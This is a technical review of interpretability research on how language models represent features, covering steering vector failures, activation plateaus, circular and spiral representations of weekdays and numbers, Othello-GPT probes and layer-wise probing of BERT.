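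Bullet points and a formal tone were among the easiest traits to produce in both models, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. Adding the same vector at every token suits a property that holds throughout a text. Rhyme depends on particular words at the ends of lines, so this method is a poor way to produce it, even if the model represents rhyme linearly.

### When a single vector fails

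Braun measured how steering changed the score of the answer that matches the behaviour relative to the other answer. For about a third of the test questions, the change went the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour, and 50% is no better than chance. If a behaviour had one direction that later layers used in the same way everywhere, these reversals should be rare.

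Two measurements on the training activations predict which steering vectors will fail. The first is the average cosine between the individual differences hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ and their mean. Suppose each difference is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a perpendicular part of length 3 that is unrelated from pair to pair. The mean over many pairs is then close to the shared part, but its cosine with each difference is only about 0.32, so the steering vector captures little of what distinguishes the two answers to any one question.

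Braun's second measurement is how well the two groups separate along the steering vector, calculated as the distance between their means divided by their typical spread. Both measurements correlated with larger effects and fewer reversals.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found much the same in six newer models, using 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. Its correlation with how strongly the output responded to steering ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models, and remained about as strong when they controlled for dataset or layer.

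Bhattarai and Alhanai tested what this ratio detects by generating artificial activations as sums of overlapping features with a known target direction. The ratio correlated strongly with how closely the steering vector matched the target (0.91), weakly with the number of other active features (−0.33), and not at all with the largest overlap between features. A steering failure is therefore poor evidence of crowding. Every artificial behaviour had a target direction, so the simulation can't show whether behaviours in real models have one. Bhattarai and Alhanai also acknowledge that the separation may be a geometric property that the model doesn't use.

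A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain most failures. For most of the behaviours Braun tested, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs, so more prompts of the same kind would hardly change the vector.

The direction of a steering vector depends on the kind of prompt used to build it. Braun built vectors for each behaviour from seven kinds of prompt, some of which added instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet their average effects were similar, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Some of the difference in direction comes from recording activations at different positions, before or after the answer letter. But a cosine of 0.07 between two working vectors is still hard to reconcile with the idea that each is a clean estimate of one feature direction.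 The vectors may share a small useful component, or the model may respond to several directions.

Braun concludes that many of these behaviours have no good linear approximation. This is evidence against the strong version of the linear hypothesis only if the behaviours are features. "Willing to hide its motives" may instead be a researcher's category for many separate properties, in which case a sum of feature directions need not contain a single term for it.

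### Small changes that the model absorbs

The theory of computation in superposition predicts that layers suppress small read-outs, since most of them are interference. A small push in a random direction should then have little effect, because it changes many features by only a small amount each. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested this in the smallest version of GPT-2. They rotated activation vectors from an early block towards random directions and measured the change in the predicted probabilities. When they started from activations from real text, the predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, but there was no such plateau when they started from random vectors.

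*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes the residual stream of a trained model as divided into plateaus, regions within which the output hardly changes. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and with model size. Moving gradually from one prompt's activation to another's typically crossed one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of the model's internal gates switched sign along the way.

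Heimersheim and Mendel also found that a push towards another real activation ended the plateau sooner than a push in a random direction. They reasoned that two real activations differ in a limited number of features, so the push is more concentrated. Heimersheim later lost confidence in this comparison because much of the gap might come from the choice of random directions.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes a similar problem with baselines in earlier work. Wes Gurnee had found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original. Lee and Heimersheim then showed that SAE errors aren't unusually harmful when compared with a more realistic baseline.

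### Single directions against mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) compared each candidate direction with mixtures of that direction and another. If a layer doesn't respond to read-outs below a threshold, a push along one feature should start to have an effect at a smaller size than a push divided between two. A push of length 1 along one feature gives a read-out of 1, while the same push divided evenly between two perpendicular features gives a read-out of 0.71 for each.

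They took 30 short pieces of web text and changed the residual stream at the last token, by default at block 2 of Gemma 2 9B. To keep the length of the vector h constant, they rotated it:

h(α) = cos α · h + sin α · ‖h‖ · d

Here d is a unit vector at right angles to h. They increased the angle α and measured how far the stream had moved near the end of the model, taking the median over the 30 texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which this distance passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half the largest distance produced by the less effective direction.

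They then repeated the measurement for mixtures cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂, where φ runs from 0 (only the first direction) to 90 degrees (only the second). If α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the single directions, they fitted the angles for the mixtures with

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

The exponent p describes how the two parts of a mixture combine. Suppose each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30 degrees. With p = 2, the equation is that of an ellipse, and an even mixture also breaks the plateau at 30 degrees. With p = 2.42, the mixture breaks it at 32 degrees. As p grows without limit, the angle approaches 45 degrees, where one part has to reach its own threshold without help from the other.

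The study compared six kinds of direction. Contrast directions came from prompts that differ in one concept, and SAE directions from the dictionary entries most active on a sample of text. MELBO directions came from an optimisation method that searches for directions that strongly affect later activations. The controls were random directions, principal components, and averages of 30 differences between randomly paired activations. The averages are the strictest control, because they differ from contrast directions only in that the pairs have no concept in common. The final column below, calculated from the equation, gives the increase in sin α that an even mixture needs at the mean p.

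| Direction type | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Median p | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 6% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 4% |
| Optimisation | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |

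The contrast directions clearly differ from every control. The evidence for the optimised directions is much weaker, because their interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps the controls' intervals.

The 33 contrast directions covered 14 concepts such as gender, tense and wealth, as well as ten natural languages and nine programming languages. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used only the 318 pairs of directions with a cosine below 0.1, because their method has to make the two directions perpendicular. This excluded the other 210 pairs, most of them pairs of natural languages, so the result doesn't cover closely related features.

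Within these limits, the contrast result held in five other models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It also held when the block, threshold, measure of response or source of text was changed. The mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. Gradually rotating the contrast directions towards random ones lowered p steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

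The fitted equation comes from a more general model, in which the response to a perturbation v depends on

Σᵢ wᵢ |fᵢ · v|ᵖ

The fᵢ are feature directions, and each weight wᵢ measures how sensitive the model is to fᵢ. With p = 2, this sum equals vᵀAv for a single d × d matrix A, however many features there are. A has at most d independent directions of sensitivity, so it can't give more than d feature directions higher sensitivity than the directions between them.

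Three feature directions 120 degrees apart in a plane show the problem. With equal weights on the squared projections, a push of length 1 along the first feature gives a total response of 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. A push of the same length at right angles to that feature gives 0 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, and so does every other direction in the plane. Unequal weights don't help, because some mixtures of the strongest features then produce a larger response than the weakest feature alone.

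A higher exponent removes this limit, but the exponent needed depends on the crowding. With p = 6, a push along the feature direction gives 1.03 and the other push in the plane gives 0.84, so the feature direction is the more sensitive of the two. With p = 3, the same pushes give 1.25 and 1.30, so it is the less sensitive.

Repeating the calculation for a million equally weighted random feature directions in 4,096 dimensions helps interpret the measured values. At p = 2.42, a push along one feature contributes 1 to the sum through that feature and about 51 through its overlaps with the others. A push in a random direction also gives about 51, so the feature's sum is only about 2% larger. At p = 4, the overlaps add up to 0.18, so the sum is 1.18 for a push along a feature and about 0.18 for a random push. An exponent of 2.42 would therefore be too low to protect a million equally weighted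 features from interference.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect the true exponent p to be higher than the measured one, because a contrast direction only approximates a feature. They tested this in a small artificial network that removes noise from its input and has 4 to 16 times as many features as its 1,024 neurons, though they place little weight on the exact numbers. For the true feature directions, p was between 3 and 3.4. For directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones, it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values in language models. The neurons use a function that is nearly flat around zero, so the network suppresses small signals by design.

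### Other explanations

A model could absorb perturbations without superposition. A reader objected that the GPT-2 results would follow if the model behaves sensibly and represents features linearly, whether or not the features' directions overlap. Heimersheim replied that some form of error correction still seemed necessary, but agreed that it need not be the form that superposition theory predicts.

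Redundancy is an alternative explanation. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests that models tolerate interference with whole layers partly because residual connections let training build many short parallel paths, none of them essential. Such a model could absorb small changes even if its features were all perpendicular. But redundancy alone doesn't explain why contrast directions should differ from their mixtures. This comparison is the 2026 study's main advance over the earlier work.

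A more serious alternative explanation is that error correction depends on regions of activation space instead of feature directions. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, sent circles of activations through several blocks and measured where each circle stretched or shrank. Points near activations from real text moved closer together. Between two real activations there was usually a barrier, a zone of strong stretching that pushes the two apart. Artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations generally had no such barrier between them. The height of the barrier distinguished real from artificial pairs almost perfectly in all three models tested.

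Finlayson and colleagues describe the areas around real activations as basins, and steering as a move from one basin to another. On this account, the push needed to change the output depends on the starting point. They tested this by steering from English to Chinese, choosing a strength for each activation that would move it into the Chinese basin. This produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens than a fixed strength did. The basin for English was much wider than those for Chinese and Greek, which could be one reason a fixed push works for some inputs and fails for others.

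A basin could be the set of activations in which the same features exceed their thresholds. But basins could also form around a curved surface on which real activations lie, with no feature directions that stay the same across the space. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept the second explanation as a possible reading of their results. Their curves are medians over 30 texts, so they don't show whether a direction is special everywhere or only around some starting points.

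A high exponent is also not a reliable sign of a feature. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise p, they found some with a high p that did not otherwise behave like features. They describe these experiments as preliminary and conclude that p > 2 appears to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

Even for directions that are features, p > 2 doesn't imply superposition. A network that gave each feature its own perpendicular direction and put a threshold on every read-out would also respond less to mixtures than to single features. The study tested 33 contrast directions in a stream with thousands of dimensions, so all of them could be perpendicular. The results do support the more limited conclusion that later layers in six different models distinguish directions that correspond to concepts from mixtures of them. Evidence for superposition would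 require the same test on more directions than the stream has dimensions.

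## Features that are not single directions

A steering vector or a linear probe treats a feature as one direction with a strength. Since 2024, researchers have found properties that networks represent in other ways. Representations of weekdays lie on a circle, those of numbers lie on a spiral, and one type of network stores the order of a sequence in the size of its activations. These cases bear on both the claim that each feature needs only one dimension and the separate claim that activations are sums of the features' contributions.

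### The strong and weak claims

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version says that some features are single directions, and the strong version says that all of them "or the vast majority" are. Lee and colleagues restate the strong version without allowing exceptions, so one feature that needs two dimensions refutes it. Smith's version is harder to refute, because researchers would have to show that exceptions are common, and nobody can yet count a model's features.

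The weak version, that some features are single directions, needs only one confirmed example to be true, and researchers have many, such as the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet. No counterexample can make it false, because a defender can always reply that the feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues point out that testing more features doesn't settle much either, because one can subdivide the properties of text endlessly and new models keep replacing those already tested.

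Most papers nevertheless rely on the weak version, that some features are directions. The survey counts 447 new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from two in 2022, and many of them cite it to justify a method such as probing or steering. But the weak version gives little reason to expect that an untested feature is a direction.

### Weekdays and months on a circle

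In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that can't be split into one-dimensional parts. Latitude and longitude together take two numbers, but if they vary independently, they are two separate features. Breeds of dog also split into separate features, because they never occur together. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it in either of these ways.

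The two coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1 are not independent. If the first is 1, the second must be 0, and if the first is 0, the second must be 1 or −1. The other condition is harder to apply to weekdays because each token names only one day. Engels and colleagues therefore used a graded measure, the largest share of points that lie close to a single line. If the seven days had seven perpendicular directions, a read-out for Monday would be zero on the other six, whereas no line passes through more than two of seven points spaced around a circle.

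Engels and colleagues looked for features that are not single directions by grouping SAE dictionary entries with similar directions and rebuilding activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three groups formed circles in calendar order, for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. All three ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 groups on the measures of irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. Engels and colleagues could interpret few other groups, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

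They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Of 144 month questions, Llama 3 8B got 143 right, Mistral 7B got 125 and GPT-2 got 10. Of 49 weekday questions, they got 29, 31 and 8 right, respectively. GPT-2 did poorly despite having the circles, so a model can represent a cycle without being able to calculate with it.

Engels and colleagues intervened by fitting a linear map from the activation at "Monday" to that day's place on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's place and replaced everything else in it with an average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

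If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a unit circle, no fixed steering vector can move every day forward by one. With Monday at (1, 0), the step to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), but the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87).

### How Llama adds six months to August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving halfway around the circle of months.

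Small subspaces of the residual stream contain the result of the addition, and their contents were copied between prompts at layer 18. Copying from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying from the month question into an addition prompt made it output 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month. When the model answered a month question wrongly, as with twenty months after October, the copied sum was still correct 63% of the time.

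This is compatible with the intervention by Engels and colleagues, but it weakens their conclusion that the circle is the basic unit of the calculation. Their intervention changed the representation at the word that names the month or day. Moving "August" to the place for "May" changes which month the later layers start from, whatever method they use to add to it. But at the end of the question, where the model computes the answer, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find the calendar circle until layers 22 to 25, well after the sum had appeared.

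Feucht and colleagues did find other circles there, on which the sum is represented with periods of 2, 5 and 10. These periods suit decimal arithmetic. On the circle of period 10, for example, the numbers 4 and 14 share a point. Changing the positions on these circles changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, but only when the researchers enlarged the circles tenfold. The calculation therefore involves features with more than one dimension.

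### A ring or seven spokes

If the weekday circle is a continuous feature, positions between days should represent times between them. Engels and colleagues reported that "very early on Monday" moves the representation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found them small. Clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases that give no time of day, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

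An intervention gave clearer evidence. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation halfway to a neighbouring day, the model's predicted departure time for a train changed by about a minute at most. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model represents time of day almost entirely outside that plane.

They also moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly in between, similar to the plateaus that earlier perturbation experiments found around real activations. The stable regions extended inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations mostly stayed near one day's spoke and moved towards the centre as the uncertainty grew.

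This brings the weekdays closer to the original picture of superposition. One can describe them as seven overlapping feature directions in a plane, with distance from the centre indicating confidence. The directions rarely interfere, because a token names only one day. The case against one-dimensional features is therefore weaker for weekdays than the circle suggests. But weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous properties such as colour for later work. They also found that the output scores of the weekday names account for part of the sensitivity pattern.

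### Numbers on a spiral

Numbers are a better test, because their representation combines a line with several circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They approximate the activation at a number a as

h(a) = C B(a)

where C is a fixed matrix and B(a) contains nine values: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle is an ordinary spiral, and here four circles share the line. The number 27 has the same place as 7 and 37 on the circle of period 10, the same place as every odd number on the circle of period 2, and its own place on the line.

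To test whether the model uses this shape, they ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with the spiral's approximation of the right number's activation. The table gives the largest increase in the right answer's score at any layer. It also gives the increases for the real activation and for two other approximations with the same number of terms.

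| Task | Real activation | Spiral | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, whole part | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The spiral does best of the three approximations on addition and subtraction, but principal components do better on the other tasks in the table, so GPT-J's representation of numbers must have some structure that the spiral doesn't capture. A spiral fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect on the model's answers, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the spiral's success. The first principal component also jumps at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones.

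The spiral is a counterexample to the claim that every feature is one direction, but it fits the additivity claim well. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a sum of three spirals, for a, b and a + b, approximates the activation at the end of an addition problem. The step that produces the third spiral from the other two is nonlinear, which the additivity claim allows. Adding two angles requires products of their coordinates, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. In GPT-J, this step happens mainly in MLP layers 14 to 18.

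### Order stored as magnitude

The onion representation is a more serious challenge to linear methods, though it comes from recurrent networks, not transformers. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a single vector as it goes. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units, a type of recurrent network, to memorise a sequence and repeat it. The smallest ones, with vectors of 48 or 64 numbers, learned the onion representation, which distinguishes positions in the sequence by magnitude instead of direction.

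A simplified version with a single number shows why this defeats a linear probe. Let A be +1 and B be −1, and multiply the second token by 0.1 before adding it to the first:

| Sequence | Stored number |
|---|---|
| A, A | 1.1 |
| A, B | 0.9 |
| B, A | −0.9 |
| B, B | −1.1 |

The sign of the stored number gives the first token, but no single cut-off can determine the second, which is A at 1.1 and −0.9 and B at 0.9 and −1.1. A decoder has to identify the first token, subtract its contribution, and read the second token from what remains.

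In this simplified version, the activation is still a sum of feature contributions, but they all lie along the same direction, so probes fail. A theory that keeps additivity but gives up linear read-outs would be of little practical use, since probes and the first matrix multiplication in every layer both rely on them.

Networks with 128 or more numbers in their hidden state learned a separate linear subspace for each position, although Csordás, Potts and colleagues say these networks were also compatible with the onion mechanism. The magnitude code may therefore arise because a smaller hidden state has too few dimensions. Transformers have less need for such a code because they keep a separate vector for every token, and normalisation makes absolute magnitude harder to use. They could still encode information in relative magnitudes, so the result is a reason to look for magnitude codes in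 transformers, but it isn't evidence that transformers use them.

### Sums of small subspaces

Engels and colleagues say that they dispute only the first half of the linear representation hypothesis, the part about single dimensions. They keep the second half, that activations are sparse sums, and write it as

h(x) ≈ Σᵢ Vᵢ fᵢ(x)

where fᵢ(x) is now a short list of numbers and Vᵢ is a matrix that maps the list to the feature's own subspace. For a weekday, the list would be the two coordinates on the circle. If every list has one number, this is the original formula. They also assume many more features than dimensions, with nearly perpendicular subspaces.

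As with single directions, the formula is trivially true without further conditions, because one "feature" that filled the whole stream would fit every activation. The subspaces must be small, and each feature must keep the same subspace and shape when the rest of the text changes. The number spiral meets the first condition, since it occupies at most nine of the stream's thousands of dimensions.

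Gupta and colleagues tested the second condition for weekdays. They collected 16-token excerpts that end in a weekday from web pages, and made six more versions of each by substituting the other days. If context and weekday simply add, a new context should shift all seven days by the same vector.

In the plane of the circle, representations of the same weekday varied between excerpts with a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted each excerpt's average over its seven versions, the spread fell to 0.23 radii, so about seven eighths of the squared variation was a shift shared by all the days. A shared shift is the condition that red squares and blue circles had to meet, and weekdays in ordinary text come close to meeting it. Some contexts also enlarged or shrank the circle, which a simple sum of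 context and weekday doesn't explain.

### Black and white, mine and yours

Another reply is that a feature can look nonlinear because the researcher has chosen the wrong feature. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on records of Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs. According to Lee and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that linear probes for black and white discs were only 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for the discs of the player about to move ("mine") and those of the opponent ("yours") were 99% accurate.

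If a model uses one direction for whether a disc belongs to the player about to move and another for which colour is about to move, a linear probe can read either of them but not the disc's colour. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if not, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. With m and t as coordinates, black discs are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each colour occupies opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate the two.

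Labelling discs as "mine" instead of by colour is a reasonable way to defend the linear account, because anyone who knows the rules can tell which discs are "mine" without looking inside the model, and the distinction suits a model that predicts moves for both sides. It also explains why the earlier colour probe failed. "Black" and "mine" are the same property only when black is about to move, so a colour probe trained on just those positions should succeed.

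However, if this reply is only that some other feature must be linear, it could excuse any failed probe. The replacement feature supports the hypothesis only if researchers specify it in advance and test it on inputs they did not use to choose it.

### Products of features

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, challenges additivity more directly, arguing that models also store how features combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 entries on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then used a second network to predict what the SAE had failed to reconstruct from the active entries. The prediction had one part that was linear in the feature values fᵢ and another built from pairwise products fᵢfⱼ, which are nonzero only when both entries are active.

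The second network reduced the SAE's reconstruction error by 23%, with 95.5% of the correction coming from the linear part and the rest from the products. Training everything together reduced the error by 41%. In that version, Claflin also measured how far the model's predictions shifted when the reconstruction replaced the real activation. The linear part alone reduced this shift by 50.9%, and adding the products raised the reduction to only 51.9%.

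Claflin also changed one of 7,500 entries that describe combinations. The effects on formal and emotional words were not additive (p = 0.027), whereas changing the linear part produced no such interaction. This evidence is limited because it comes from one entry, chosen for its sensitivity to those two properties.

Large product terms would not necessarily refute additivity, since "birthday surprise" could count as a separate feature, as "red square" could. But 50,000 entries form 1.25 billion pairs, and a theory that needed a new feature for most of them would explain very little. The products contribute little, which suggests that this model is far from needing that many features.

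### The arrangement of the directions

Some researchers accept that activations are sums but argue that superposition leaves an important gap, because it explains why feature directions overlap but not which ones are close together. Randomly reassigning the seven weekday directions among the days would preserve the number of features, their sparsity and the total overlap, but the arrangement of the directions would no longer reflect calendar order. Nobody could detect this loss from a complete list of features and the texts on which each is active.

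Correlations in text can explain some of this order, as they did for the circle of months in small networks. But the overlaps between all pairs of directions determine their arrangement, except for how it is rotated. Taking the correlations as given therefore means assuming much of the structure the theory was meant to explain. Gupta and colleagues cite a more general approach by Modell and colleagues (2025), which relates the geometry of activations to the structure of an underlying space of feature values. On such an account, months form a circle because the concept is cyclic.

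A model doesn't necessarily use a meaningful arrangement for the computation that arrangement seems suited to. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, places the months in order but then adds using decimal numbers. The objection also doesn't rule out additivity, because vectors can be added however they are arranged.

### What could still refute the hypothesis

Lee and colleagues propose making the hypothesis testable by stating it for one feature at a time. A researcher has to name the model, the layer, the feature, the collection of texts and the permitted error in advance. The feature is linearly represented if some linear map predicts its value within that error. The claim that the model uses the representation is separate and requires an intervention with a predicted effect on the output. Specifying the layer matters because the main theorems supporting linear representations cover only the last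 layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers.

Such claims can fail under this definition. Disc colour in Othello-GPT is not linearly represented unless the permitted error is very large, and neither is the second token in the onion example. But the definition allows a feature's value to be a list of numbers. Weekdays therefore pass if one defines the feature as a position on a circle, because the map that Engels and colleagues fitted from activations to a circle is linear, yet the same survey lists weekdays as a counterexample. "Red" also passes in the network with one neuron for every coloured shape, even though that network is not additive in colour and shape.

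Testing additivity requires comparing combinations, as in the test with seven weekdays in the same context. If the spread between contexts had stayed near 0.65 after subtracting the shared shift, that test would have shown that weekday and context do not add in that plane. The hypothesis therefore remains falsifiable when it allows small subspaces, as long as researchers fix the subspace and the feature before they look at new contexts. The claim that every feature is a single direction has less support, and the number spiral is the best evidence against it in transformers.

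Smith raises the possibility that a model may know something without having any feature for it, which none of these tests covers. A chess program could find legal knight moves through many small rules, with no activation that represents how knights move. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith argues that some knowledge must work this way. If a program chose its moves by consulting an internal board, it would still need some way to choose moves on that board, and so on. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that its title should have stated outright that the strong hypothesis is wrong, and that this regress probably rules out any version in which every feature also has a meaning people can understand.

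## Grammar and meaning followed from layer to layer

People often picture a transformer as a series of layers that attach notes to the words of a text. In *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, the journalist Timothy Lee and the cognitive scientist Sean Trott follow the unfinished sentence "John wants his bank to cash the" through an imaginary model. The first layer marks "wants" and "cash" as verbs. The second marks "bank" as a financial institution and "his" as referring to John. They suggest that when a 96-layer model processes a story, a character's vector might record by the 60th layer that he is male, married to Cheryl and currently in Boise.

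Lee and Trott stress that the example is hypothetical and that later layers can modify notes as well as read them. Taken more literally, as a set of labels that only grows, the picture is the accumulation claim, and it makes four predictions:

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Information appears in a regular order, with grammar before meaning | The order changes with the sentence or the measure |
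| Information stays readable in later layers | Newly trained probes fail there |
| It keeps the same direction | A probe from an earlier layer fails, but a new one succeeds |
| New notes leave old ones undisturbed | Adding one note changes how the model uses another |

In models that process text from left to right, such as GPT-3, however, the vector at "bank" receives nothing from "cash", because "cash" comes later. If "cash" is needed to determine which kind of bank is meant, the model has to store the answer at "cash" or at a later word.

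### What probes found in BERT

Much of the evidence on order comes from BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT fills in missing words, and its layers can use the text on both sides of a word. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for eight kinds of linguistic information in the 24-layer version of BERT. The "pipeline" is the sequence of steps in older language software, which first found each word's part of speech, then the grammatical structure, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. Like most of the studies below, the paper counts an attention layer and the MLP after it as one layer.

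Tenney and colleagues kept BERT's weights fixed and trained a classifier for each task. Each classifier received only BERT's vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicted a label. For example, one classifier might receive the vectors for "John" and "his" and predict whether they refer to the same person. Any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from what BERT had encoded in those vectors.

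They used two measures. For the first, called mixing weights, the classifier received a weighted average of the vectors from all layers, and training chose the weights. The other measure, cumulative scoring, used a series of classifiers, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δₗ is the improvement when layer l becomes available, the expected layer for a task is

Σₗ l Δₗ / Σₗ Δₗ

Suppose a classifier scores 80 with the starting vectors alone. Adding layer 1 raises the score to 88, and it stays there until layer 11 raises it to 90. The improvements are 8 and 2, so the expected layer is (1 × 8 + 11 × 2) / 10 = 3, even though layer 3 adds nothing.

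Tenney and colleagues report the same order on both measures: first parts of speech, then grammatical structure, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over most of the network. The starting vectors alone were enough to identify 89% of the parts of speech, so in most cases no layer had to add that information.

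Individual sentences often departed from the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers first labelled "toronto" as a city, and changed the label to a sports team only after they had identified it as the thing being "smoked". They therefore identified the word's role in the sentence before they settled on what kind of name it was.

Cumulative scoring can't show whether information stays readable, because each classifier also has access to all the earlier layers. Tenney and colleagues chose this design partly because BERT might discard information in later layers. Probes of separate layers suggest that some of it fades. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found that part-of-speech information in a Dutch version of BERT was less available in the last layer than in the middle. *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025) used probes to recognise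 phrases of the type "day to day". The probes were best at rejecting scrambled versions at layer 9, and accuracy generally peaked in the late-middle layers. A lower score in the last layers could mean that the information is gone, or only that it is harder for that kind of probe to read.

### An order that depends on the measure

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the claimed order statistically. The expected layers for the eight tasks correlated strongly with the pipeline order (r = 0.933), but the average layers according to the mixing weights had a much weaker correlation (r = 0.319), which could easily be chance with only eight tasks. Every task had its largest single improvement in the first four layers, and six of the eight had it in the first layer.

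As the invented example shows, a task with many easy cases and a few hard ones can have the same expected layer as a task that BERT solves entirely at layer 3. The strong correlation may therefore reflect how many hard cases each task contains more than when BERT begins to represent the information. Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit equally well with a different account, in which grammar and meaning develop in parallel through all the layers and meaning is spread more evenly.

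They reached a similar result for an earlier study by Ganesh Jawahar and colleagues, which used ten tasks. Tasks about surface properties, such as sentence length, did best in low layers. Without those tasks, the rank correlation between a task's best layer and its place in the supposed order was only 0.27. Some of the labels are also debatable, since the study counts subject number and verb tense as semantic. For tense, accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11. Picking a best layer is therefore almost meaningless, but the small difference is decent evidence that tense stays readable.

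Niu and colleagues then built a probe that learns, for each sentence, how much weight to give each layer and token. The layers given the most weight varied with the sentence, the probe's random starting weights and the length of its training. The tokens given the most weight were much more stable. To identify whether the subject was singular or plural, the probe gave the most weight to the subject noun in nearly every layer, and to identify tense it gave the most weight to the verb. For BERT, these results support the idea that information is attached to particular words more than the idea that it appears in a fixed order across layers. But the probe's weights don't show which layers and tokens the model itself uses.

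### Grammatical number from noun to verb

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) traces how a model makes a verb agree with its subject and tests each step by intervening. The main model is Pythia 70M, with six blocks and a width of 512. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on the layer updates instead of the residual stream, so the dictionary entries describe what each layer adds to the stream.

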